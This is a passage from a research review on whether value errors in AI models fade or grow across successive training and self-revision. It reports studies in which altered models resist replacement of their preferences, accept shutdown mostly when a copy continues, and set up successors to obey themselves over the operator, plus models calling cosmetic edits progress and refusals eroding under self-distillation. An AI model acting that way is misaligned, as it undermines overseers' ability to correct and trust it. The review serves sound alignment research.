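### Correcting bad examples beats deleting them

An AI system that finds bad examples while preparing its successor's training data can delete them or correct them. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) compared the two approaches using Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba with 14 billion weights. The starting dataset had 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and the same number of ordinary chat examples. After training on the full dataset, the model gave misaligned answers to 28.5% of the test questions. Epifano then either deleted a fixed portion of the bad examples or had another model rewrite them as good advice, and trained a fresh copy of the model on the result.

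| Share of bad examples treated | Misaligned answers after deletion | Misaligned answers after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Deleting even half the bad advice hardly helped. Correcting a quarter of the bad examples led to much less misalignment than deleting half of them, even though it left a larger share of bad data (37.5% versus 33%). So the correct answers evidently had an effect beyond lowering that share. Rewording bad advice without fixing it gave no clear benefit.

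Each figure is an average over only three training runs, and the difference at 10% is too small to be sure of. The advantage of correction at 25% also appeared in a second base model and with bad financial advice.

Epifano then trained each misaligned model for another 107 steps. Training on corrections of the original bad advice reduced misalignment from 28.5% to 2.4%, and training on correct answers to other medical questions reduced it to 2.5%. Ordinary chat data reduced it only to 14.9%. The objection about answer length applies less here, because the sets had the same number of examples and approximately the same total answer length.

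In terms of the equation above, one round of training on good medical advice removed about 92% of this error, and one round on ordinary chat removed about 48%. These high repair rates depend on correct answers from a model that did not have the flaw. In a real succession, the flawed system might be writing the corrections, so Epifano's results are a reason for worry as well as hope. A mediocre overseer might be able to spot and delete bad data, but that achieves little, and the larger gain requires knowing the right answer.

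### Repair without protection

In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether repair has to address the bad data. They misaligned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by training it to express unpopular tastes in art, which raised its misalignment score from 0.03 to 0.49. The score averaged four tests: a quiz on common falsehoods, Betley's open questions, and two scenarios in which the model could try to disable its monitoring or frame a colleague.

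They then tried four repairs of 2,000 examples each. Two used correct financial or medical advice, and the third used general-knowledge questions. The fourth trained the model to distinguish its own news summaries from those of another company's model. All four lowered the average score to between 0.05 and 0.08. On two open models the results varied more, and correct advice generally worked best.

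The results were different when Tagade and colleagues gave the good training before the bad. On one open model, training on correct financial and medical advice worsened the damage from later training on bad financial advice. Self-recognition training gave the most consistent protection, but it was not the most effective in every case.

Outside training can easily add or remove this error, and good training beforehand gives uneven protection. This does not quite match either view of succession. In a wide basin, something about the system itself would pull it back towards alignment, but these models mostly went wherever their latest training data pushed them. The repairs also call for caution, because other researchers have found repaired models that still misbehave on prompts resembling the original bad data, and Epifano did not test whether the repair survives more training.

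An older finding offers a partial explanation. In 2024 Jiaming Ji and colleagues argued in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned models tend to revert towards what they learned in pretraining, the long first stage of training on very large amounts of text. A few thousand bad answers are very little training by comparison, so it is not surprising that a little more training removes their effect. But the developers' own safety training is also small compared with pretraining. If there is a pull, it is towards what the model learned in pretraining, and it helps alignment only where that happens to be good. Later work by Anna Soligo and colleagues complicates this explanation without overturning it. Their 2026 result, which Epifano recounts, was that broad misalignment is a more stable outcome of bad fine-tuning than a narrow bad habit, which a model learns only under an added constraint.

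### Seven traits copied through many cycles

A longer chain can show whether a planted error grows. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, ran the broadest test so far. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They planted seven traits in open models:

- bliss, a mystical and gushing tone
- misalignment, in the form of risky financial advice
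- hopelessness
- lucky, a superstitious optimism
- sycophancy
- pessimism about the shares of the chipmaker NVIDIA
- misanthropy

In each case, Roe and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on a small seed dataset that displayed the trait. They then had this seed model generate new data, trained the next model on that data, and repeated the process. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each generation's answers to 12 questions for trait strength and coherence, each from 1 to 100. They counted a run as amplification if the trait score was at least 15 points above the seed model's in the fourth cycle or later. They chose 15 points so that random variation in the scoring would not count.

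Under this criterion, a trait that holds steady at a high level does not count as amplified, and a seed model that already scores above 85 can't qualify. "No amplification" therefore covers both traits that faded and traits that survived intact.

The experiments used three training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the new model is trained to imitate its predecessor's answers to requests for advice. In document fine-tuning, it is trained to imitate free-form documents that its predecessor wrote, which stand in for the AI-written internet text that will be in future models' training data. With both methods, each cycle normally restarted from the original model, so only the generated data passed from one generation to the next. The third method, direct preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

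Under supervised fine-tuning, traits grew rarely and erratically. The lucky trait grew when the seed dataset had 24 examples and each later cycle used 30 or 40. With 26 seed examples, it faded to almost nothing by the sixth cycle. This difference looks much more like chance. It is not the kind of threshold in the equation, where large errors grow and small ones shrink, because two more examples should, if anything, have planted a stronger trait.

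Roe and colleagues checked whether growth would recur by rerunning cases of it with new random numbers. It recurred in 43 of 170 runs when they kept the same seed model, and in 1 of 170 when they also retrained the seed model. Recurrence varied widely by trait: with the original seed model, hopelessness grew again in 20 of 30 runs and lucky in none of 20. Their seed datasets also produced starting traits that ranged from weak to very strong, and they found no consistent threshold across that range. Of these studies, this comparison comes closest to the test that varies the starting error, although the starting strengths were hard to control because one or two examples made a large difference for some traits.

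In larger runs, with 250 or 1,000 generated examples per cycle, the bliss trait stayed at roughly the same level, and with enough seed data it lasted for at least 20 cycles. Roe and colleagues regard this as good news for safety because each generation shows the trait at most about as strongly as the one before. But as the two views are defined, an error that persists counts as a knife-edge outcome. Real developers use far more data than any of these experiments did, so this persistence may be more relevant than the fading seen with less data.

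Document fine-tuning produced amplification in 12 of 270 trials, about 4%. Five involved bliss, five NVIDIA and two misalignment. In the most striking examples, the amplification occurred with 30 documents per cycle and disappeared with 50. But these cases held up somewhat better than the supervised ones when Roe and colleagues changed other training settings.

Models also tended to break down as a trait grew. At its peak, the lucky trait consisted mostly of repeated emojis, and hopeless models got stuck repeating apologies. Developers would notice and discard such a model. Sycophancy is a worrying exception, because the amplified models stayed fluent while praising users' plans to stop taking medication or avoid surgery.

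### Where growth was reliable

The preference experiments, in which each cycle continued from the previous model instead of restarting, produced a different result. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, as if users always preferred the newest version. The lucky trait grew in every run that used 80 or more pairs per cycle, and some runs ended at an extreme. Bliss also grew strongly, and misanthropy grew moderately. Misalignment, the trait closest to a dangerous value error, rose very slightly.

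Coherence scores stayed fairly high in most of these runs, although sentences became much shorter. Roe and colleagues consider this setting the most worrying of those they tested, because a model can become much more biased while still appearing to work. Sycophancy is their main practical concern, because users may keep rewarding it.

The growth mostly vanished when each cycle started from the original model. The one exception combined a large dataset with a learning rate that did not decline during training, but in that case too the trait stopped rising after the second cycle.

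Some older studies did find that biases grew. As Roe and colleagues recount, Ze Wang and colleagues saw a political bias strengthen when they repeatedly trained GPT-2, a small early model, on its own political articles, and Wenda Xu and colleagues found that training on a model's own outputs increased its preference for its own writing. Yi Ren and colleagues proved, for an idealised learner, that repeated training amplifies biases the model already has, and confirmed it in a preference experiment on answer length. That theory may be compatible with the fading of planted traits. If repeated copying favours a model's original leanings, a planted trait would tend to fade, while an error that came from pretraining could grow. Roe and colleagues planted all their traits, so their results provide little evidence about errors from pretraining.

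### A safe model that trained itself out of refusing

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, started with no planted error. They used self-distillation, in which one model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a prompt plus a short extra text, or cue, while the student receives only the prompt. Training adjusts the student to match the teacher's probability for each next word, so the student learns to act as if the cue were there. The updated student then becomes the teacher for the next step.

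Developers can ordinarily use this method to give the teacher helpful feedback and train the student to work without it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead used cues that should not have affected safety, such as "Excellent" and "I like Owls". They trained the models on 20 harmful requests, all of which the original models had refused or answered safely. They then tested the trained models on 440 other harmful questions from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark that measures how often a model complies.

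With "Excellent" as the cue, compliance rose from 26% to 94% in Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion weights, and from 31% to 97% in the Qwen3 model of the same size. Phi-4 took four passes through the 20 prompts (80 updates), and Qwen3 took six (120 updates). In those runs, the student learned from answers the teacher wrote. With the same cue, compliance rose less, to between 47% and 57%, when the student wrote the answers. The owl cue also had large effects, raising Phi-4's compliance to 89%.

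Self-distillation with a control cue, "Do not help with my request", left compliance about the same or lowered it, so self-distillation does not destroy refusals with every cue. Before training, the other two cues had also left the models' compliance unchanged or reduced it, so testing them on the original model would not have revealed the danger.

Feedback newly written for each request had a similar but weaker effect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instructed another model to act as a pleasant user, accept refusals and never press for compliance. In one version, this simulated user commented on each of Qwen3's answers. It praised the early refusals, but compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 55%. The user gave only positive feedback, so it also praised harmful answers once they appeared. In the other version, the user stated only a style preference, such as for clear explanations, before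 Qwen3 had answered. Compliance then reached as much as 64%.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported peak figures. After excluding models that had begun to produce gibberish, they picked the stage of training with the highest compliance on a separate set of validation questions. This is a reasonable way to show that a failure is possible, but it overstates the compliance a developer would find at an arbitrary stopping point. Scores on tests of mathematics and instruction-following did not fall, so the usual checks of ability would not have detected the change.

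#### Ordinary prompts and larger models

In early trials, self-distillation on randomly chosen harmless prompts did not cause misalignment. The researchers then searched for harmless prompts that would, by estimating how far an update on each prompt would push the model towards the answers of an already misaligned model. They trained on the prompts with the highest estimates. Compliance rose to 53% or 83% in Qwen3, depending on whether the student or the teacher wrote the answers, and to about 70% in Phi-4 in both cases.

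This deliberate search does not show how often ordinary data would cause the problem, but random prompts may be less safe than the early trials suggested. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained on the 20 harmless prompts with the *lowest* scores, Qwen3 became slightly safer, but compliance in Phi-4 rose from 26% to between 47% and 55%. Mixing random harmless prompts with harmful ones did not reliably protect the models either. With only five harmful prompts out of 20, Qwen3's compliance reached 72% when the teacher wrote the answers, but fell to 14% when the student wrote them.

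Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested the "Excellent" cue on six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights. Misalignment increased more in larger models. The smallest model became slightly safer, while compliance in the largest rose by 64 percentage points. The researchers suggest that larger models respond more strongly to the text in their context, so a cue shifts their predictions further and each update has more to copy.

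This is evidence against the hope that repair gets easier with scale, but it is limited to one family of models and one cue. Larger models also started with lower compliance, which gave them more room to rise. The trend is hard to interpret at the top of the range, because the 14-billion-parameter model had gained about 66 points in the main experiment and the benchmark had little room left for further gains. The proposed mechanism is sensitivity to context, which is different from a larger model defending its own aims.

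### Does carrying weights over explain the difference?

Roe and colleagues found that errors mostly hold or fade, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that a safe model becomes almost fully compliant. An obvious explanation is that Roe's team usually restarted from the original model, whereas Abdel Sadek's team carried the changed weights into every new step. Both teams ran variations that help test this explanation.

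| Study | What each round trains on | Where each round starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues | Predecessor's chat answers | Original model | Traits mostly fade or hold |
| Roe and colleagues | Predecessor's chat answers | Latest model | Much the same (hopelessness only) |
| Roe and colleagues | Predecessor's documents | Original model | 12 amplifications in 270 trials |
| Roe and colleagues | Predecessor's documents | Latest model | No significant growth |
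| Roe and colleagues | Preference for the newer model's answers | Original model | Mostly no growth |
| Roe and colleagues | Preference for the newer model's answers | Latest model | Reliable growth |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | A teacher that changes with the student | Latest model | Large rise in compliance |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | A teacher frozen at the start | Latest model | No rise |
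| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | The original teacher's 20 safe answers | Latest model | Slight fall in compliance |

The explanation is about half right. All the reliable growth occurred where weights carried over, but carrying them over was not enough by itself. It made little difference to plain imitation of chat answers or documents, and a frozen teacher produced no growth.

In both cases where the error grows, each round renews the push that moves the model. In the preference experiment, each training cycle moves the model away from the original's answers and towards its own latest ones, starting from where the last cycle ended. In self-distillation, the cue shifts the teacher slightly away from the student, training moves the student to match, and the cue then shifts the new teacher again. A frozen teacher gives the student a fixed target, so the student stops moving once it reaches that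 target. Plain imitation provides no push because a model that imitates itself already matches its target.

The two processes can end up far apart. If each restarted copy keeps 90% of its predecessor's trait, about 12% of the original trait remains after 20 rounds, and even perfect copying would only preserve the original amount. If weights instead carry over and each round adds three points to the trait, it rises by 60 points over 20 rounds, even if it began at zero.

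The procedure in the self-distillation study added a little new error at every step (b in the equation), and nothing in the loop removed any, so the study did not test whether a small initial error would amplify itself. Without repair, errors accumulate wherever the threshold lies. The study is therefore strong evidence that an innocuous training method can add a lot of error, but weak evidence about how large an error a system could help to correct. The preference experiment comes closer to a self-amplifying error, because the contrast between preferred and rejected answers widens as the trait grows. However, the experimenters supplied the preference, and the model did not choose what to pass on.

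One further experiment would run the self-distillation procedure but train a fresh copy of the original model to match each new teacher. If compliance still rose sharply, restarting from the original model would be a weaker defence than Roe and colleagues hope. A second experiment would keep the weights carried over from round to round and add a little repair in every round. Roe and colleagues propose something similar, alternating preference training with imitation of a fixed, curated dataset. Researchers could vary the amount of repair to find out how much is needed to offset the new error.

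### How closely these chains resemble succession

Developers often train a major new model from scratch, which resembles a restart. Between major models, they may keep updating the same weights, for instance with new data on user preferences, which resembles the continual case. On this evidence, errors are more likely to build up during these repeated updates than in the switch to a new model.

A laboratory restart also removes more of the predecessor's influence than a real one does. When Roe and colleagues went back to the original chat model, they recovered all of its developers' safety training without extra work, and the flawed predecessor influenced only a small set of new examples. A model trained from scratch has no such original to return to. If its predecessor filtered the pretraining data, graded the answers and wrote the safety tests, the error could enter at every stage. Restarting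 protects against small changes accumulating in the weights, but much less against a flaw in the process that produces each new model.

The fading traits give less support to a wide basin than they seem to, because none of the models tried to remove a flaw. The traits faded because copying is imperfect and the original model didn't have them. A good trait planted in the same way would presumably fade for the same reasons.

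It is also unclear how well these measurements reflect a model's values. How often a model refuses harmful requests can be a poor guide to whether its aims are harmless. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never been safety-trained to refuse. It scored 7% on their misalignment measure because it behaved badly in a few narrow areas, but it was not broadly malicious. Epifano found the reverse pattern in a model trained to cheat on tasks, which cheated readily but refused more often than before and still looked aligned on the standard questions.

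Abdel Sadek and colleagues also found that the change in their models was concentrated in the first few words of each answer, where a model starts either to refuse or to help. That fits losing a shallow habit better than developing a new aim. Such a model could still do severe harm, because anyone could ask it for dangerous help. But a high compliance rate is not evidence that the model would pass on a hidden purpose to its successor.

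Bliss and superstitious optimism are even further from the errors that Christiano and Gillen disagree about. They are ways of speaking, and the experimenters measured each with a dozen questions. Emergent misalignment is a better stand-in, particularly in Tagade et al.'s scenarios about monitoring and colleagues, although the models in those scenarios had no tools to act with. Its quick reversal is evidence against the knife-edge view only for errors that a model does not defend. None of these experiments gave a model an aim of its own, told it that retraining would remove that aim, and let it influence the training.

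## Experiments in which models revise themselves or shape a successor

In several experiments from 2026, models rewrote their own instructions or guiding documents, or chose how to set up a successor in a hypothetical case. None of these experiments began with a known value error, so they are better evidence of what models keep and change when given a choice than of whether models would repair a flaw.

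### Six models that rewrote their own instructions

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six commercial models rewrite their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. This is a shallow form of self-revision because it changes a model's instructions but not its weights, which hold everything the developers trained into it.

Each run started with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new one, held test conversations with a copy of itself that used the draft, wrote up the results, and adopted or rejected the draft. When it adopted one, it left a handover note for the next version. It could also end the run by declaring that no further change would help. Most of the runs that didn't end this way stopped at a limit of 20 versions, but Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 versions.

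Stroganov ran each of six models three times under each of three instructions, for a total of 54 runs. Under "Freedom," the model had no set goal. Under "Happiness," its goal was to make itself happier. Under "Improvement," its goal was to create a better version of itself, and it had to decide what "better" meant. The table shows how many runs the model itself ended.

| Model | Freedom | Happiness | Improvement | Drafts rejected |
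|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 16% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 4% |

The model generally mattered more than the instruction. The two Claude models stopped in all 18 runs, 14 of them by the third version, while GPT-4o adopted nearly everything it wrote. Each cell had only three runs, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

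Stroganov calls this stopping "convergence", but it differs from convergence in a basin. A model that stops after two versions because its own tests found nothing wrong will keep any error those tests missed. Dearnaley's argument requires a system to keep changing as long as a real mismatch remains, and stopping early could violate that requirement as easily as meet it.

Repeated revision achieves little if the changes are cosmetic. In GPT-4o's long run, the fiftieth version kept the eight sections of the forty-ninth and swapped some adjectives, such as "Unbounded" for "Enhanced". GPT-4o described this in its note as a "remarkable evolution". Grok-4 added the words "health literacy" to one line and called the result a genuine step forward.

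#### Whether the revisions improved anything

Stroganov checked a sample of the changes from the improvement runs. For each change, he generated new answers to one of the model's own test questions under the old prompt and the new one. The model, running on the old prompt, then picked the better answer without knowing which was which. He counted a verdict only if it stayed the same when he swapped the order of the answers. Gemini-3 Pro was no longer available for this check.

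| Model | New version better | Old version better | No consistent preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Most of the Claude models' wins came from their first prompt, which replaced an empty one. Of their six later changes, two made the results better, two made them worse and two made no difference. GPT-5.1 made its answers worse by its own standard more than twice as often as it made them better, and it did not detect this. None of the models allowed for chance in their own tests. Stroganov found no mention in 631 notes and declarations that an apparent improvement might be luck.

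These comparisons concern the quality of answers rather than values, but they bear on Dearnaley's requirement that repeated changes make net progress, because a system that cannot tell whether a change helped cannot reliably improve on it.

The models' own tests also rarely touched on values. Only 4% of GPT-4o's 531 test conversations in the improvement runs raised a difficult ethical case, and none contained a request that could be either harmless or harmful. For Claude Opus 4.5, the shares were 21% and 8%. Opus also challenged its copy's first answer in 7 of its 9 longer conversations, while GPT-4o did so in none of 162. GPT-4o's tests would have been unlikely to expose a value error planted in it.

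#### Stable words and uncertain conduct

Stroganov looked for values in the first and last prompts of all 54 runs. Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared in most runs of every model and were already present in the first prompts. Helpfulness appeared in most runs of every model except GPT-4o, which stated it in only four of nine. No model wrote a value that favoured deception, manipulation or power-seeking.

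Individual words were less stable than this suggests. In 22 runs, the words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty disappeared between one version and a later one. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its prompt from 269 words to eight ("Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together.") and lost the words for helpfulness and uncertainty. The model's own tests showed no loss of ability between an intermediate 50-word version and the eight-word one.

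That example shows that a value word can disappear without an obvious change in conduct. It is more worrying that a model can mislead people while its prompt includes honesty as a value. Stroganov did not run the first and last versions through any standard test of behaviour, and he warns that he measured stability only in the text of the prompts. The models' weights also never changed. Their conduct may have stayed good because of their original training, whatever the prompts contained, and a flaw in the weights could have persisted even if the prompt included instructions against it.

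Stroganov also asked the five models that were still available about their values directly, without any self-revision. Each model's final prompts were closer to its own direct answers than to those of any other model, so the models mostly wrote down values they already had. Their persistence through revision is reassuring if the starting values are good, but a bad value that persisted in the same way would be a knife-edge outcome.

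A single instruction could also change the prompts a lot. In the improvement runs, 99% of the prompts mentioned the user, compared with 31% in the happiness runs. By the tenth version of one happiness run, GPT-4o had removed every reference to being an AI. These results show that self-revision depends heavily on what the overseer asks for, but they don't show that the models would have treated users worse.

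### Naam's test with guiding documents

The technology writer Ramez Naam ran a test closer to the question of values. Some developers write a long document that sets out how their models should behave, such as the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude. In *What Happens When AI Aligns Itself?*, Naam (2026) had AI models edit the documents that define their own principles. Every model added rules to make itself more honest, to protect people from harm more diligently, and to put the wellbeing of users and society above that of the company that made it.

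Naam calls the experiment "surprisingly positive" but also warns about Anthropic and loss of control. The post's public opening gives the main result but not which models took part, what text they started from or how many rounds there were. *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026), an interview from earlier that month, refers to "recursive constitutional conventions", so the models may well have edited their documents repeatedly. Without the missing details, readers cannot tell how much the wording of the task influenced the edits.

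A supporter of the wide-basin view would point out that the models had a chance to weaken their rules but strengthened them instead, and that models from different companies changed them in the same direction. If their successors learn from the edited documents, they should start with better guidance than these models did.

Someone who holds the knife-edge view would expect the same edits. Developers already train models to speak well of honesty and protection from harm, so even a model with a serious hidden flaw will probably add more of both when asked to improve its principles. The edits show which rules the models approve of, but not that the models found a mistake in their own values or that a model trained on the new text would act on it.

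The rule about the company is harder to classify. It may bring a model closer to what most people want, but it also moves the model away from what its developers wrote. Dai makes the same distinction, between a basin around human values and one around the overseer's intentions.

Edits that gave a model more independent standing, or more room to refuse, would distinguish the two views better than edits about honesty. Refusing a harmful instruction can protect people, but a model allowed to refuse correction can also preserve its own flaws. On the knife-edge view, this is how a small error becomes permanent. Supporters of the wide-basin view would have to show, by testing the model's behavior, that it still accepts correction when it disagrees.

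In his interview, Naam says he would like people to use their AIs to check each other's. A follow-up experiment could apply this idea by having models from other companies judge each edit without knowing who wrote it. The editor and the judge would then be less likely to share the same blind spots.

### Coding agents with assigned values

In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) studied a different kind of self-improvement, in which an agent running on Claude Opus 5 repeatedly rewrote a program to solve a task. The agent kept nothing from earlier sessions except the code and notes it had saved. Its instruction file contained a short statement of values on how to choose the next change.

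Liang and colleagues used four sets of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values: openness and its opposite, conservation, plus the pair self-enhancement and self-transcendence. Agents given openness were instructed to prefer bold changes to small, safe ones. One control group received no values, and another received an irrelevant text of similar length. Each group had 10 runs of 15 sessions on each of six tasks, including packing circles into a square and playing a variant of Tetris.

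Across all six tasks, an openness run's chance of beating a run without values was 38 percentage points higher than its chance of losing to one. A conservation run's chance of winning was 27 points lower than its chance of losing. The values also changed what the agent built. On a programming-contest problem, every openness run ended with a different type of search from the one every conservation run kept. The programs started out similar and grew less alike over the sessions.

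So a few lines of text can have effects that build up over many rounds, because each session starts with the code that earlier ones wrote. But as in the self-distillation experiments, something outside the agent renewed the influence each time. Here, the framework restored the same values before every session, so the growing differences do not mean that the values themselves became stronger.

In a variation on the contest problem, Liang and colleagues let the agent revise its values in every session. The gap in scores between the groups shrank to about a third of its earlier size, as openness runs scored lower than before and conservation runs scored higher. Both changes were statistically significant. Most of the revised value statements became advice about the particular task and grew to several times their original length.

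Chains with different starting points approached the same level, which looks like the pattern a wide basin predicts, but that level was in the middle. Revision weakened the most useful values as well as the least useful ones, as would happen if new text simply diluted the old. The measurements were also scores on one task, and neither boldness nor caution is a value error. The result suggests that an assigned disposition can fade when a model edits it freely, so any planted-error test will need to distinguish this fading from repair.

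### What models chose for a successor

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, asked whether a model's idea of what "I" means affects how it would set up its successor. They fine-tuned five open models on 1,200 short exchanges for each of five self-conceptions, which produced 25 altered models:

- Weights: the model is its file of trained numbers.
- Instance: the model is the program now running and its current conversation.
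- Family: the model is its whole series, including later versions.
- Goal: the model is its objective, whatever that may be.
- Preference: the model is its stable preferences, whatever they may be.

The exchanges described only what the model was and when it would cease to exist. Hao and Ho filtered out anything that expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgement.

The altered models nevertheless became more protective of whatever they identified with. Compared with the original models, the Preference models rejected a proposal to replace their preferences 24 percentage points more often, and the Goal models rejected a proposal to replace their objective 8 points more often. However, the altered models often became more willing to accept changes to other things.

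Preference models accepted their own shutdown 84% of the time when an identical copy would take over their work, but only 13% of the time when an unrelated system would. A developer who tested shutdown while a copy kept running could therefore mistake such a model for a corrigible one.

Hao and Ho then described a case in which the model had developed a much more capable successor and would soon retire, leaving a backup. The model could train the successor as a continuation of itself, make it obey the model and its backup ahead of the operator, or make it an independent system that followed the operator.

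| Self-conception | Continuation of the model | Obeys the model first | Follows the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Weights | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| Instance | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Family | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Preference | 43% | 17% | 41% |

The original models almost always followed the operator. Family, Goal and Preference models did so less than half the time, and most of that drop was a shift to choosing continuation. Hao and Ho argue that this is because a successor can share a model's series, objective or preferences, but cannot be the same set of weights or the same running program.

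In another case, the model controlled the mix of examples that would teach the successor what "I" means. It could leave the six groups of examples equal or raise one to half of the total. The altered models raised the group for their own self-conception in 67% to 88% of answers. The Instance models did so in 69%, even though no successor could be the same running program.

#### Keeping preferences while deferring to the operator

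Another case tested whether the models wanted to continue themselves or only to spread their beliefs about identity. No backup of the model would survive, and the model chose whether its successor would keep what the model identified with and whether to train the successor to identify with it. Family, Goal and Preference models chose to keep it in 94%, 98% and 96% of answers. They almost never gave the successor something different and trained it to identify with that.

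The original models matter more here, because Hao and Ho had not given them a new self-conception. When asked about their preferences, they passed these on to the successor in 98% of answers. Together with the first case, this poses a problem for the wide-basin view, because the same models gave the operator authority over the successor but also kept their own preferences in it. If those preferences contained an error, the successor would inherit it even though the original model looked obedient.

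However, the model could only keep its preferences or install different ones that it had no reason to think were better. It could not choose a corrected set or let the operator decide. A model could reasonably keep its preferences under these conditions and still accept a correction when someone showed it a mistake.

Training that contained no bad advice and no goals cut the models' willingness to hand a successor to the operator from 96% to less than half. This fall fits Christiano's caveat about small changes that push a system out of the basin. The training also made the kind of change Byrnes worried about, since it altered how the models understood themselves without any step that looked like a betrayal.

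All of these figures come from answers to multiple-choice questions about imagined situations. The models had no tools and built nothing. Hao and Ho trained each altered model only once and did not test whether the effects survive further training. The figures show that a model's stated choices about a successor are easy to shift in a direction that would preserve errors.

Models can also pass on errors without being asked to make a choice. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that misaligned models passed on their misalignment through outputs that looked harmless.

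### Measures of drift and what they miss

SAHOO, a monitoring framework for self-improving systems, includes a Goal Drift Index to help detect when a model that revises itself over many rounds is going wrong. The index combines changes in the meaning, wording, structure and statistical pattern of the model's outputs into one score, and a high score is a reason to pause the revisions and inspect the model.

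Stroganov's data show that the wording part can mislead when used alone. He measured the overlap between successive prompts as the share of their combined distinct words that appeared in both. GPT-4o's typical overlap was about one half, yet the judge could not tell its old answers from its new ones. GPT-5.1 usually kept more than 85% of its words in the improvement runs, but its answers more often got worse than better. A monitor based only on wording would have flagged the wrong model. Measures of meaning should do better, but they would still have to track conduct as well as text.

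A drift index measures how far a system has moved from its starting point. A system that starts with a value error and keeps it therefore has zero drift, while repairing the error counts as drift. Developers can use the index to detect changes in a good system, but they need a second reference point to judge whether a flawed one is improving. This could be a copy without the error or a written standard that the system did not help to write.

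### A test with a planted error

None of the studies above planted a value error and then left the flawed model to revise itself, though existing work covers the parts of such a test. Roe and colleagues planted traits and followed them for many rounds, but their models made no attempt to remove them. Stroganov's models tried to improve, but started with no known flaw. The following design combines a planted flaw with attempts to improve.

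Researchers would fine-tune copies of one model, giving each copy one of two kinds of error. The first should be a careless habit that the model rejects when asked about it, such as flattery. The second should be an aim that the model defends, such as steering users towards an invented company's products. For each kind, researchers would prepare copies that err in about 5%, 15%, 30% and 45% of test decisions. They would have to measure these rates before continuing the experiment, because the strength of a planted trait is hard to control. A control copy would receive the same amount of harmless training instead.

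**Letting the model revise itself.** In each round, the model would read a correct description of how it should behave and run any tests it chose on copies of itself. It would then write or correct a fixed number of training examples, and the researchers would fine-tune it on them. The revision has to change the weights, since a new system prompt might only hide the flaw. Each round should also start from the latest weights, because going back to the original model would remove the planted error without any repair.

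**Disclosing the flaw.** Half of the chains would receive only the general description, and the other half would also be told exactly what was wrong. The comparison would separate two reasons for failure that have different remedies. A model that repairs the flaw only after being told has trouble finding errors, which better tests might help with, while one that leaves the flaw in place even after being told is protecting it.

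Ordinary chat data alone removed nearly half of the misalignment in Epifano's experiment, so a third set of chains should train on the same quantity of ordinary examples that the flawed model did not help write. Only improvement beyond what this third set shows would count as self-repair.

**Measuring conduct.** People who take no part in the revision would write the final tests and keep them secret until all the rounds were over. The tests should include long tasks with tools, in which the error would affect the result and nothing suggests that anyone is watching. People, or a model from an unrelated family, would score them. The researchers should also record the values the model states in each round, because it might quickly learn to disown its aim but stop acting on it only slowly, or never. This would be one of the test's most important possible findings.

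Four sizes of two kinds of error, plus the control, make nine starting models. With three treatments, three repeats and five rounds, the test needs 405 small fine-tuning runs. With the round figures used earlier and no new error, an error of 0.15 would fall to about 0.10 in the first round. Researchers could detect that fall with about 400 independent test decisions per model. For an error of 0.05, they would need far more decisions or several rounds to see a clear fall.

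| Result on the secret tests | What it counts against |
|---|---|
| The defended aim stays or grows from a start of 5% or 15%, even after the model learns of it | Wide-basin view |
| The defended aim falls to the control's level from starts of 5%, 15% and 30%, by more than ordinary training achieves | Knife-edge view |
| Flattery falls but the defended aim does not | Either view, if it is meant to cover all errors |
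| Errors fall only when the model learns of the flaw | Wide-basin view, for errors that nobody has found |
| Every chain gets worse, including the control | Neither, because the revision process itself is adding error |

Both sides should agree to the table before anyone runs the test, because each could explain away an unfavourable result. If the aim survives, supporters of a wide basin can say that the model was too weak to understand what its developers wanted. If it disappears, Gillen can say that an aim planted by a little fine-tuning is shallower than the ones he fears, and that the description of good behaviour made it visible. The first explanation would be less convincing if the aim also survived in larger models. The second would be harder to answer, and the best reply would be to plant the aim earlier and more thoroughly, during the long first stage of training, and omit it from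 the description.

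## Experiments in which one AI aligns another

In AI succession, one system will usually train a different one rather than revise itself. Anthropic's researchers have come closest to this arrangement by having Claude models research ways to make another model behave better.

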